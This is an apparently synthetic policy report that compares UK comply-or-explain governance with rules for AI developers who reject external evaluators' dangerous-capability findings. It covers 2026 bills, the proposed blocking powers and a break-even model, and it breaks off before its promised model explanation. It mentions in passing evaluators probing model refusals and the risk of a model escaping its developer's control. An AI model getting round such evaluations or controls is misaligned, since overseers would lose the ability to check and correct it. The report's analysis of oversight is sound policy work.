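# Comply-or-explain codes as a model for AI developers that depart from external safety findings

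## How comply-or-explain works and what an evaluator's finding is

Comply or explain is a form of regulation under which a company either follows a stated practice or publicly explains why it does not. The best-known example is the UK Corporate Governance Code (the Code), a set of standards for the boards of companies listed in London. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator for auditing and corporate reporting, publishes the Code and revises it every few years.

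Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes let outside bodies test those models for dangerous abilities. If such a body concludes that a model needs extra protections before release, the company may disagree. Under an approach borrowed from Britain's comply-or-explain codes, the company would either act on the conclusion or publish its reasons for not doing so. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how comply-or-explain operates in British corporate governance, where it covers routine matters such as how long a chair may serve.

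### A chair who stays past nine years

Under Provision 19 of the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the chair should not remain in post more than nine years after first joining the board. Long service can weaken a director's independence, and Provision 10 lists nine years on the board as a warning sign.

Archie Norman became chairman of the retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) in September 2017, so his nine years were due to end in September 2026. On 14 October 2025, the company announced that it wanted him to stay (Bloomberg Law, *M&S Extends Chairman's Tenure to Help Move on From Cyberattack*, 2025). According to the announcement, *Marks and Spencer Chairmanship* (2025), a committee of non-executive directors (board members with no management job) had consulted shareholders, executives and advisers before deciding. The extension was to last three years in principle, but independent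 directors would review it every year and shareholders would still vote on Norman annually.

Marks & Spencer gave fuller reasons the following year in its *Corporate Governance Statement 2026* (2026). The board valued continuity because a long-term overhaul of the business was still under way and the company was dealing with the aftermath of a cyberattack. It also noted strong support from shareholders. Companies that kept a chair past nine years mostly cited continuity, the chair's experience or the need for an orderly handover, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025).

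In the same statement, M&S correctly reports compliance with every provision then in force, including Provision 19. The statement covers the year to 28 March 2026, and Norman had not yet reached nine years by then. If Norman stayed on as planned, M&S will have to disclose the departure (its failure to follow a provision) in the next annual report, naming Provision 19, stating the period and giving its reasons. The declaration can be very short. Uniphar's *Corporate Governance Statement* reports that the Irish healthcare company follows every provision except Provision 19, because its chair has served more than nine years.

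A shareholder who finds the reasons weak can question the board and vote against the chair, since under Provision 18 every director stands for re-election each year. If 20 per cent or more of the votes go against the board's recommendation, Provision 4 says the company should announce how it will find out why. But the Code does not oblige a chair to leave. On its web page for the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, the FRC answers "No" to the question of whether chairs must resign after nine years, but adds that boards must think carefully and offer an explanation.

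The nine years run from the day the person joined the board in any role, which can produce odd results. Graeme Watt became chief executive of the IT company Softcat in April 2018 and its chairman only in August 2023. His nine years therefore end in April 2027, before he has chaired the board for four. In June 2026 the company extended his term by up to three years beyond that point, as Softcat's *Extension of Chairman's tenure* records. (His is a less ordinary case than Norman's, because Provision 9 also recommends against a chief executive becoming chair of the same company.)

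Provision 19 now allows flexibility twice, once in its own wording and once through the general freedom to explain a departure. An early draft of the Code's 2018 edition appeared to set a firm nine-year limit, which alarmed companies because it would have caught 19 chairs in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies. Board Agenda (2018) reported that the FRC then added wording that lets a board extend the period "for a limited time" with a clear explanation. Under a literal reading, a board that grants a short extension and explains it has followed Provision 19. In practice, companies declare such extensions as departures, and the FRC counts them that way.

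Departures are common. Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of a new random sample of 100 companies. In its latest review, 39 had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). Chair tenure was among the most frequent subjects. The number of companies departing was 73 in 2022, 63 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, but because the sample changes, these figures do not track the same companies over time.

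### Principles, provisions and the duty to report

The Code consists of lettered principles and numbered provisions. The principles are high-level statements, and every covered company must apply them and report how it did so. The provisions are specific practices, and a company may depart from one if it explains why.

Under Principle F, a chair should show objective judgement throughout their tenure, and under Principle K, the board should consider its members' length of service and refresh its membership regularly. Provision 19 supports those aims with a nine-year limit on the chair's tenure. M&S may exceed the limit but must still meet the aims, so a good explanation has to show how the board will keep its chair objective in year ten or eleven by some other means. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) sets out five criteria for explanations and calls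 an explanation better evidence of good governance than box-ticking compliance, especially where a provision does not suit the company.

The duty to report against the Code comes from the Listing Rules, not from the Code itself. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, makes these rules, and companies must obey them to keep their shares listed. The current requirement is rule 6.6.6R in the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report*. Item (5) requires a company to state how it has applied the Code's principles, in enough detail for shareholders to evaluate this. Item (6) requires it to state whether it complied with all relevant provisions throughout the accounting period. If it did not, it must identify the provisions it did not comply with, give its reasons, and, for provisions of a continuing kind, state the period of non-compliance.

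Item (6) does not require the reasons to be good. A company that admitted its chair had stayed for a tenth year and gave a weak reason would have done roughly what item (6) demands, whereas one that reported full compliance would be making a false statement in a document the Listing Rules require. The FRC draws much the same line in its *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), a comparison with American rules, where it notes that the Listing Rules require the reporting but that it is for shareholders to consider its content. The FRC has also found several companies that reported full compliance but had departed from a provision without disclosing it. These undeclared departures are a different problem from weak explanations, because they leave shareholders with no explanation to weigh.

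As of December 2026, the 2024 edition of the Code applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. Provision 29, which requires boards to declare whether their most important internal controls work, started a year later. The Code covers companies in two listing categories, commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds, wherever they are incorporated. A second rule, DTR 7.2.3R, requires companies to explain departures from whatever governance code they are subject to, but under the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements* a listed company that satisfies items (5) and (6) of rule 6.6.6R also satisfies DTR 7.2.3R. The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and changes a cross-reference to the climate item in rule 6.6.6R, so the rule's numbering is worth checking after that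 date.

### Why the Code relied on disclosure

A committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury wrote the first version of the Code and reported in December 1992, after a run of British business scandals that included the collapse of the bank BCCI and of Robert Maxwell's publishing empire. In the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a book of essays for the Code's twentieth anniversary, Sir Roger Carr traced such failures to too much power in too few hands, opaque reporting and owners who took little interest until it was too late. When the committee reported, one person commonly served as both chair and chief executive.

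Cadbury's committee preferred a code to legislation. Ira Millstein, an American lawyer who later worked with Cadbury on international standards, attributed this to Cadbury's belief that no single prescription is right for all times and places. A law on boards has to fit every company it covers, but a code can set stricter standards because a company that a recommendation doesn't fit can explain why it departs from it. Baroness Hogg, who chaired the FRC when the essays appeared, cited audit committees as proof. UK companies adopted them long before a European directive required them, and with stricter standards of independence than the directive could impose.

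These accounts come from admirers of the Code, in a volume that the Code's own publisher produced. The volume also includes a sceptic, Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance in Brussels. He argued that explaining is embarrassing, which pushes companies to conform even where another arrangement would serve them better. He suggested dropping "comply" and keeping only "explain". If he is right, companies have less freedom to depart from the Code in practice than on paper.

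By Becht's count, every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted Cadbury's code by 2012, with the United States as the notable exception. A 2006 EU directive made the approach part of European company law by requiring companies on regulated markets to publish a governance statement and explain any departures from their code.

### Developers, thresholds and findings

In this report, a developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Several developers have published a safety framework, which describes how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023.

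Safety frameworks rely largely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework, or in some places a law, requires a specified response. A threshold for biological weapons might be the point at which a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training turn a known pathogen into a weapon. The response might be stronger security or a delayed release.

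An evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk assessments. Some evaluators belong to governments, like the UK's AI Security Institute, and others are independent non-profits, like METR. Evaluators can't directly measure how close a model is to a biological-weapons threshold, so they have to infer it from partial evidence. They might ask the model expert-level questions about laboratory work, compare how well novices plan an experiment with and without its help, or try to get past its refusals of dangerous requests. A threshold finding is the evaluator's conclusion, based on this evidence, about whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

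Suppose a developer has finished training a model and set a date for its public release. Its safety framework contains a biological-weapons threshold like the one just described. Before releasing any model that crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, including better filters for dangerous requests and stricter checks on who is using the model. An outside evaluator tests the model and reports that it crosses the threshold. The developer disagrees because its scientists believe that the tests mostly measured book knowledge, and that amateurs fail because they lack hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot supply. The developer wants to release the model on the planned date without the added safeguards.

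In this case, the developer would comply by holding the release until the safeguards are in place, and depart by releasing without them. A comply-or-explain rule would let it depart if it did so openly and published its reasons. On these facts, either side could be wrong about the model. The evaluator may have overrated it because it does well on exams, or the developer may be rationalizing a release it badly wants.

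The resemblance to M&S is limited. The FRC wrote Provision 19 in advance for every listed company, knowing that nine years would suit some of them badly. M&S argues that this general recommendation is a poor fit for one company in the middle of an overhaul, which is the sort of argument comply or explain exists to allow. M&S does not dispute the date Norman arrived, and it need not dispute that most boards benefit from a new chair after nine years.

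The developer makes a different kind of argument. It wrote the general rule that release waits when a model crosses the threshold, and it still accepts that rule. It disputes a factual judgement about one model, made by people who have examined that model. "Our circumstances are different" is a weak reply to an evaluator who has already looked at the circumstances. The developer has to show that the evaluator got the answer wrong, and readers can't tell whether it has succeeded unless they see the test evidence and understand it. That is much harder than judging whether a retailer needs continuity.

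The Code's nearest equivalent is probably Provision 10, which lets a board judge a particular director independent despite one of the listed warning signs, if it clearly explains why. This is a judgement about an individual, but the warning signs are only rules of thumb. A board that overrides one is not contradicting an outsider who has examined the director and concluded that she lacks independence.

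## Deciding whether a safety finding should bind or only require an explanation

The developer in the biological-weapons example could refuse to have its model tested, have it tested and reject the conclusion, or accept the conclusion but respond in a way its safety framework does not prescribe. Whether a rule should let it release the model on the planned date depends on which of these it does.

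### What a right to depart would mean

A right to skip the evaluation would let the developer release an untested model and publish its reasons, a bit like letting a company explain why it has no auditor. The developer might have a respectable reason, such as that the model is a small update to one an evaluator cleared last month, or that every qualified evaluator is busy. But readers would have only the developer's word for what the model can do.

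Comply or explain is an awkward fit when the developer rejects the finding itself, because nobody can "comply" with a statement of fact, such as that the model could help a novice make a weapon. No sensible rule would stop the developer from saying it disagrees, but the rule has to settle whose view governs while the dispute is open. It could make the evaluator's finding final, or let the developer try to overturn it before a court or a second evaluator. Under comply or explain, the developer could act on its own view as soon as it had published its reasons.

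A developer might instead accept that its model crosses the threshold but propose releasing it only to a few hundred vetted laboratories, rather than adding the safeguards its framework prescribes. This case is closest to Provision 19 of the UK Code, where the aim is fixed and the company proposes another way of meeting it. The substitute may be a poor one, but both sides are arguing from the same facts. A developer that accepted the finding and added no protection would be in a much weaker position, because its only explanation could be that it thinks the benefits are worth the danger.

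### How far the corporate case for flexibility carries over

The usual defence of comply or explain is that companies differ, that directors know their own company better than the people who wrote the code, and that the shareholders who pay for a bad decision can do something about it.

Differences among developers and their models are a weak reason for a developer to dispute a finding about its own model, but a stronger reason to change how it responds. For example, a filter that makes sense for a public chatbot may be pointless for a model that only a few laboratories can use.

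Developers have a stronger argument based on what they know. They know what went into training, have run tests the evaluator never saw, and can watch how people use earlier models. The evaluator may also be wrong. But the developer loses money every week it waits, so it is poorly placed to judge its own case.

The comparison fails because shareholders have protections that the potential victims of a developer's mistake lack. If Archie Norman's extra years as chair of Marks & Spencer go badly, most of the loss falls on shareholders, who received the explanation, vote on him every year and can sell their shares. If a developer is wrong about a biological-weapons threshold, the victims may never have used its products, and although they can read the explanation, they have no vote. Shareholders can also remove a chair in year eleven, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a model whose weights (the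 numbers that make up a trained model) are already on the internet.

Delay can hurt outsiders too. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that capable models need to reach government and the defenders of critical infrastructure quickly. A model that finds software flaws helps people fix them, and some of those flaws will stay open while its release is delayed. Still, a developer can usually release a wrongly withheld model later. The corporate case therefore supports letting developers choose how to respond to a finding and giving them a fair hearing on the facts, but it gives them little claim to the final decision when the harm would be irreversible and would fall on other people.

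### What Sarbanes-Oxley made mandatory

Corporate law also makes some requirements binding, whatever explanation a company offers. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 requires the audit committee, the group of directors who hire and oversee the outside auditor, to be independent. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be affiliated with it, and stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that breaks the rule. The regulator gives newly listed companies up to a year to make the whole committee independent, but a company cannot extend that period by explaining why it wants longer.

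Sections 406 and 407 of the same Act only require disclosure. A company must say whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and whether its audit committee includes a financial expert. If it lacks either, it must give the reason. (The exchanges have since required listed companies to adopt a code of conduct, so they have less choice on that point than the Act suggests.)

This split makes sense, whether or not Congress had this reasoning in mind. A shareholder can judge for herself how much the absence of a financial expert matters, but if management's friends chose the auditor, an explanation in the annual report doesn't help her much, because she no longer knows whether the figures are true. By the same logic, AI developers should be required to undergo evaluation, and their evaluators should be required to be independent.

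The nearest American counterpart to the safety finding itself is probably the auditor's opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, generally does not accept accounts that carry an adverse opinion, however good the company's reply. But auditors work to detailed standards developed over decades, and evaluators of AI models have nothing comparable yet.

### The 2026 proposals

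OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes requiring a federal evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the system as deployed. CAISI could recommend mitigations but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

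The evaluation requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the law would set a time limit for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the limit for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty.

OpenAI's blueprint is close to comply or explain, but it doesn't clearly require a developer to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. The British Listing Rules require a company to give its reasons, whereas the blueprint calls for a developer to disclose how it responded, and "we did not adopt the recommendation" would arguably satisfy that. The blueprint says elsewhere that companies should explain why any remaining risks are appropriately managed, so a drafter could add that explanation to the disclosure requirement. The blueprint also calls for enforceable consequences when companies fail to meet their transparency,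 reporting and safety obligations, and it rules out blanket protection from liability for severe harms.

Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, under which an adverse finding could lead to much more than disclosure. Covered developers would have to engage a qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims.

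Under the enforcement options the framework lists, a government agency could act if a developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. Those grounds protect the evaluation itself. The agency could also act if the evaluator or the developer's own risk assessment found that the developer's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

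The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Read literally, the ban applies to the developer's next models, so it might not stop the release that prompted the finding.

Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers could limit the agency by requiring it to seek any remedy in court, letting it act only on the listed violations and not on its own view of the risk, and giving developers fast judicial review. Lawmakers could also start with a lighter-touch model and revisit the choice as evaluators improve. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a shorter statement of the same proposals, repeats this last suggestion but insists that government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

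By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report of the bill's terms. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

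"Imminent" risk is a much stricter standard than the "significant" risk in the June framework. A finding that a model could help a novice make a weapon might not meet it, since nobody may be trying yet. Many threshold findings would then not trigger the blocking power, and another rule would have to govern them. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), Mark Neely, a governance adviser in Sydney, expects the bill's success to depend on matters like the meaning of "imminent" and the burden of proof. He warns that regulated companies tend to set standards at a level they can meet.

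Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposes that a developer halt further development or deployment while a dispute over whether a mitigation is adequate remains unresolved. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which ARI published in August, gives this as an example of the conditions for stopping work that every safety framework would have to state. Federal standards would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and government examiners would do the testing, at least at first.

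Under ARI's separate emergency power, an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The ordinary halt has no such time limit. An examiner who raised a mistaken doubt could stop a project for months, which gives developers a strong reason to settle even when they are right.

### The case against an evaluation that cannot block

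Fatima Faisal Khan's (2026) commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, shares its title with the OpenAI blueprint it examines. She argues that "mandatory" in the blueprint ends up closer to "advisory", because a developer that disagreed with CAISI could still deploy, restrained only by embarrassment before deployment and liability after it.

Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of what the blueprint covers, but weakest for catastrophes. A lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack, and a developer can still go ahead with a release after a warning against it is published. Lehane, defending OpenAI's position a month later, wrote that CAISI could help prevent harm, so that safety would rely less on accountability afterwards. It is hard to see how an evaluator could reliably prevent harm if a developer may overrule it.

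She also objects to the deadline. If CAISI has too few people to finish on time, the developer can release the model anyway, so understaffing weakens the rule. A House draft she cites would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year, and she expects it to lack experts more than computing power. She suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

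The best reply to Khan uses points she concedes. She accepts that OpenAI's design avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its release, and calls that a legitimate value. She also points out that the field has no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even chemical and biological capability. A binding finding would therefore give legal force to a measurement that competent people dispute.

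The worry about a censor is already a practical one. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, President Trump has taken control of new model releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. ARI likewise says the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. These accounts are evidence against unlimited discretion, but they are also a reason to write the criteria into law.

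The reply is a good argument against giving CAISI a veto now. It does not justify the deadline rule, because an extension would give CAISI more time without giving it a veto. It is also weaker against a power that a court must approve, as in Anthropic's October draft.

### What Congress has done since

Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026, but the leading bills have moved away from an evaluator that can only advise. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). On 23 July Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

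The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats ordinary findings and emergencies differently. The largest developers would retain a licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them. The evaluator would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the opinion would go to the Commerce Department.

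A developer that failed to answer would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Answering but declining the corrections is not among the offences in that part of the bill, and a clause about evaluators' licences expressly mentions the possibility that a developer will not carry them out. A developer that broke its own published framework would commit a separate violation. For ordinary findings, the July text therefore comes close to comply or explain, and it usefully lets the evaluator respond to the explanation. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

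Later drafts kept or strengthened the power to block. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted such a power and a duty of care for AI companies. In November, three House members from both parties published an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act followed.

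On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the SAFE draft with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release, and SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

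Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues also note that SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Obernolte does not formally back the revised FRONTIER Act. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any unfinished bill.

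### What a right to depart is worth

Whether developers should be free to depart from a finding depends partly on how often evaluators are wrong and whether developers can recognize the errors. There are no good figures for either, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are truly over a threshold. The evaluator catches 90 per cent of those 5 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 95. On average it makes 4.5 correct findings and 9.5 wrong ones, or 14 in all. About two-thirds of its findings are therefore wrong, even though it judges any given model correctly nine times out of ten, because there are so many more safe models to be wrong about. (It also misses half a dangerous model on average, but no rule about departures changes that.)

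If every finding binds, 9.5 safe models are delayed for safeguards they don't need. Suppose instead that developers may depart from findings, and do so for 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. They then release 7.6 safe models without delay, but also 0.9 dangerous ones. If developers can't tell wrong findings from right ones and depart from 60 per cent of both, they release 5.7 safe models without delay and 2.7 dangerous ones.

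Let D be the harm from a dangerous release and W the harm from a wrongful delay. Let f be the share of wrong findings that developers depart from, and r the share of right ones. Allowing developers to depart prevents more harm than it causes if 9.5f × W > 4.5r × D, or D/W < 9.5f / (4.5r). The table gives this break-even ratio for each case. Its last row replaces the developer's judgement with a second evaluator's.

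| Who may set a finding aside | Safe models freed | Dangerous models released | Worth it if D is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, departing from 80% of wrong and 20% of right findings | 7.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 × W |
| Developers, departing from 60% of both | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 × W |
| A second evaluator with the same error rates | 8.55 | 0.45 | 19 × W |

The 2.1 in the second row is the ratio of wrong findings to right ones, so it would be the same whether developers departed from 10 per cent of all findings or 90 per cent. It can improve only if developers are better than chance at spotting the evaluator's mistakes.

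D is an average over many dangerous releases, most of which may cause no harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrongful delay costs $100 million and an attack would cost $20 billion. In the first row, the right to depart is worthwhile only if fewer than about 4 per cent of dangerous releases lead to an attack. In the second, the limit is about 1 per cent. If D were 100 times W, developers would need to depart from roughly 95 per cent of wrong findings and only 2 per cent of right ones for the right to be worthwhile. Companies under commercial pressure seem unlikely to manage that. A departure is easier to allow if the developer substitutes a decent safeguard, because that lowers D.

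An appeal to a second evaluator does better than either group of developers in the table, and it does not let a company judge its own case. The figure of 19 rests on the optimistic assumption that the two evaluators make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on exam-style questions, for example, both will mistake book knowledge for laboratory skill.

Better evaluators also make the right to depart less valuable. If the false-alarm rate fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, there would be 1.9 wrong findings for every 4.5 right ones. Even the more discerning developers in the first row would then break even at 1.7 instead of 8.4. That fits Anthropic's suggestion of starting with a lighter rule and tightening it as evaluators improve, provided the potential harm from a mistaken departure is small enough to risk in the meantime.

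## Writing an explanation for a departure

A developer that departs from a finding under a comply-or-explain rule has to write an explanation. The FRC has advised British companies on writing such explanations since 2012, and most of its advice applies to the biological-weapons case. But the advice assumes that the company and the reader agree on the facts.

### The FRC's five criteria

Under the FRC's March 2026 guidance, an explanation should begin with the context and background, meaning which provision the company has not followed and what led to that. A reader can then look up the provision and compare it with what the company did. The FRC complains about companies that report compliance "except as set out below" and leave readers to search the annual report for the exception.

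The company should then describe its alternative arrangement and justify it convincingly. A reader can check whether the rationale supports this particular arrangement or would justify almost any arrangement. A sentence or two is enough if a director resigns without notice and leaves the board short of independent members, but if a chair is staying past nine years, the FRC looks for clear reasons and the criteria the board used to evaluate them.

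The guidance also covers risks and mitigating actions. The FRC's example is a board that loses independent directors, which could leave a few people in effective control of the company. Even a board that sees no current risk should describe what might go wrong later. A reader can then match each safeguard to a risk. At Marks & Spencer, for instance, the yearly review of Archie Norman's extension is a safeguard against the risk that a long-serving chair loses objectivity.

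Next, the company should say whether and when it intends to comply. A date lets readers hold the company to its plan. If the departure is indefinite, the FRC suggests explaining what circumstances would lead the company to review it.

Finally, the explanation as a whole should be understandable and persuasive, in plain language and with enough detail for investors to evaluate the choice. For a chair who was not independent when appointed, the FRC's test is whether the benefits of keeping that person outweigh those of appointing a new, independent chair. Length is a poor guide to quality, since the FRC's November 2026 review found that the most effective reports were not necessarily the longest.

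The FRC calls these criteria "a helpful checklist" and lets each company decide how far to address each one. A company whose explanation omits the risks has therefore ignored some advice but broken no rule. But under the new Principle C, in effect since January 2025, boards that report departures should explain them clearly, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*. Companies must apply the principles, so clarity is no longer optional. The principle doesn't define "clear", though, and the FRC explains the term on its website with much the same list.

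### How the criteria changed

The criteria come from two meetings of senior investors and company representatives that the FRC and London Business School held in December 2011. The meetings were partly a defence against a change on which the European Commission was consulting. The FRC believed the change would have let regulators rather than shareholders decide whether an explanation was complete. The FRC (2012) quoted its chair, Baroness Hogg, on Europe's drift towards more prescriptive regulation when it announced the results.

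The FRC had also looked informally at about 60 annual reports and found that some companies merely asserted that they were different. *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012), the FRC's report of the meetings, gives the example of a company that combines the roles of chair and chief executive and explains only that the board considered this the right thing to do. That is a reason "in a technical sense", but it gives shareholders nothing to assess.

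Participants proposed that companies give the context, a convincing rationale, the mitigating action and any time limit, and agreed that explanations should be understandable as well as persuasive. These points cover all five of today's criteria. The FRC's *The UK Corporate Governance Code* (2012), published that September, included the first four in its introductory text. Its preface also criticised the "fungus" of boilerplate, generic wording that would fit any firm.

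The FRC set out the five criteria in separate guidance in February 2021, after finding only four explanations it considered high quality among 74 departures. That guidance left companies some judgement about how far to address each criterion, but said "we expect companies to address all the criteria". The 2026 version omits this sentence, a warning that shareholders' support is no substitute for a full explanation, and an instruction to explain indefinite departures afresh each year. The FRC previously expected a more comprehensive explanation for an indefinite departure, but now says more detail is "likely to be helpful".

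The softer wording responds to the FRC's (2026) concern that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard departures with suspicion, leading companies to declare full compliance even where another arrangement would have served them better. The FRC therefore addressed the guidance to investors and proxy advisers (firms that advise investors how to vote) as well as companies. Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, said a well-reasoned explanation was "not a red flag".

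That makes sense if the worry is that companies are too timid to depart. With AI developers, the greater worry is that they will depart too readily, and readers most need to hear about the risks when a developer would rather not discuss them. A rule for threshold findings should go back to the 2021 wording and make every item compulsory.

It should also borrow from the European Commission's *On the quality of corporate governance reporting ('comply or explain')* (Recommendation 2014/208/EU). The Commission's list largely overlaps with the FRC's. It has no separate item for risks, although readers must be able to assess the consequences of the departure. The Commission also asks companies to describe how they decided to depart, which is not among the FRC's criteria. For an AI developer, that description could reveal whether those responsible for the launch overruled those responsible for safety.

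### How companies have explained departures

Provision 9 recommends that a chair be independent when appointed. In an appendix to its guidance, the FRC quotes three explanations for departing from this provision and considers all of them vague.

One company wrote that it had "fully explained and justified" the matter when it appointed the chair, so readers have to find an old document to see the explanation. Another wanted to retain the chair's skills and ensure continuity of service for customers, but gave no reason to think that a successor would lack the skills or disrupt the service. (In the fuller quotation that the FRC printed in 2021, the chair writes of "my skills and experience".) At a third company, the non-executive directors had "determined" that the chair continued to lead the board effectively. They may well be right, but the company didn't give their reasons.

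None of the three companies explains why its chair was not independent in the first place, what risk that creates or how long the arrangement will last. They also don't compare the chair with a possible replacement, although the FRC specifically wants companies to do so.

Provision 21 recommends that an outsider run the board's performance review at least every three years. Eight companies in the FRC's 2025 sample departed from it. In one weak explanation that the FRC paraphrases, a company used an internal questionnaire instead and considered its anonymity enough to produce honest feedback. The company describes the alternative and gives a reason to trust it, but doesn't say when an outsider last reviewed the board, why none did so this year, whether one will in future, or what the questionnaire found.

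The FRC's fuller example is better. A company was due for an external review in 2021, but there had been many changes to the board, and each year the nomination committee decided that an external review would be of limited benefit. The company instead ran internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 using a third party's survey, and would decide during 2025 what to do next.

A reader can assess this explanation and object to it. The external review was already more than three years late. Most companies regularly appoint new directors, so the company could give the same reason indefinitely, and a changing board arguably has more need of an outsider's view. The company also commits only to making a decision and doesn't say what would lead it to bring in an external reviewer. The explanation is more robust, as the FRC says, but it still gives no date for the last external review and identifies no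 risk.

The FRC's model of a good explanation comes from Rolls-Royce. Under Provision 32, a director should have served on a remuneration committee, which sets executives' pay, for at least 12 months before chairing one. Ruth Cairnie, who chaired the committee at Rolls-Royce, left the board at the end of 2019 after becoming chair of another company. Irene Dorner replaced her on 1 January 2020, five months after joining the committee.

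Rolls-Royce gives all those dates, so a reader can work out that Dorner was seven months short. It then lists experience that might make up for the shortfall. She had attended six of the committee's meetings since joining the board, served on the audit committee for four years and consulted shareholders about the new pay policy alongside Cairnie. Earlier in her career she spent two years running human resources for 55,000 unionised workers at HSBC. Most of these facts are easy to check, and they bear directly on whether she could do the job.

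The FRC credits Rolls-Royce with meeting all five criteria, which is a little generous. The company never names a risk, such as the chance that executives might too easily sway an inexperienced chair on pay. Readers have to infer the risk from the experience the company cites to address it. Rolls-Royce also doesn't say whether another director already had the 12 months. Neither gap matters much, because so little is at stake.

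### Two explanations for the biological-weapons case

Suppose the developer in the biological-weapons case goes ahead with its release. A weak explanation might read like this:

> We take safety seriously and value the work of external evaluators. A recent evaluation of Model A raised questions about biological risk. After careful review, our safety committee concluded that the model's benefits outweigh its risks and that our existing safeguards are appropriate. We will continue to monitor the model and strengthen our safeguards.

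A much stronger one is possible on the same facts, with some further details invented for the purpose:

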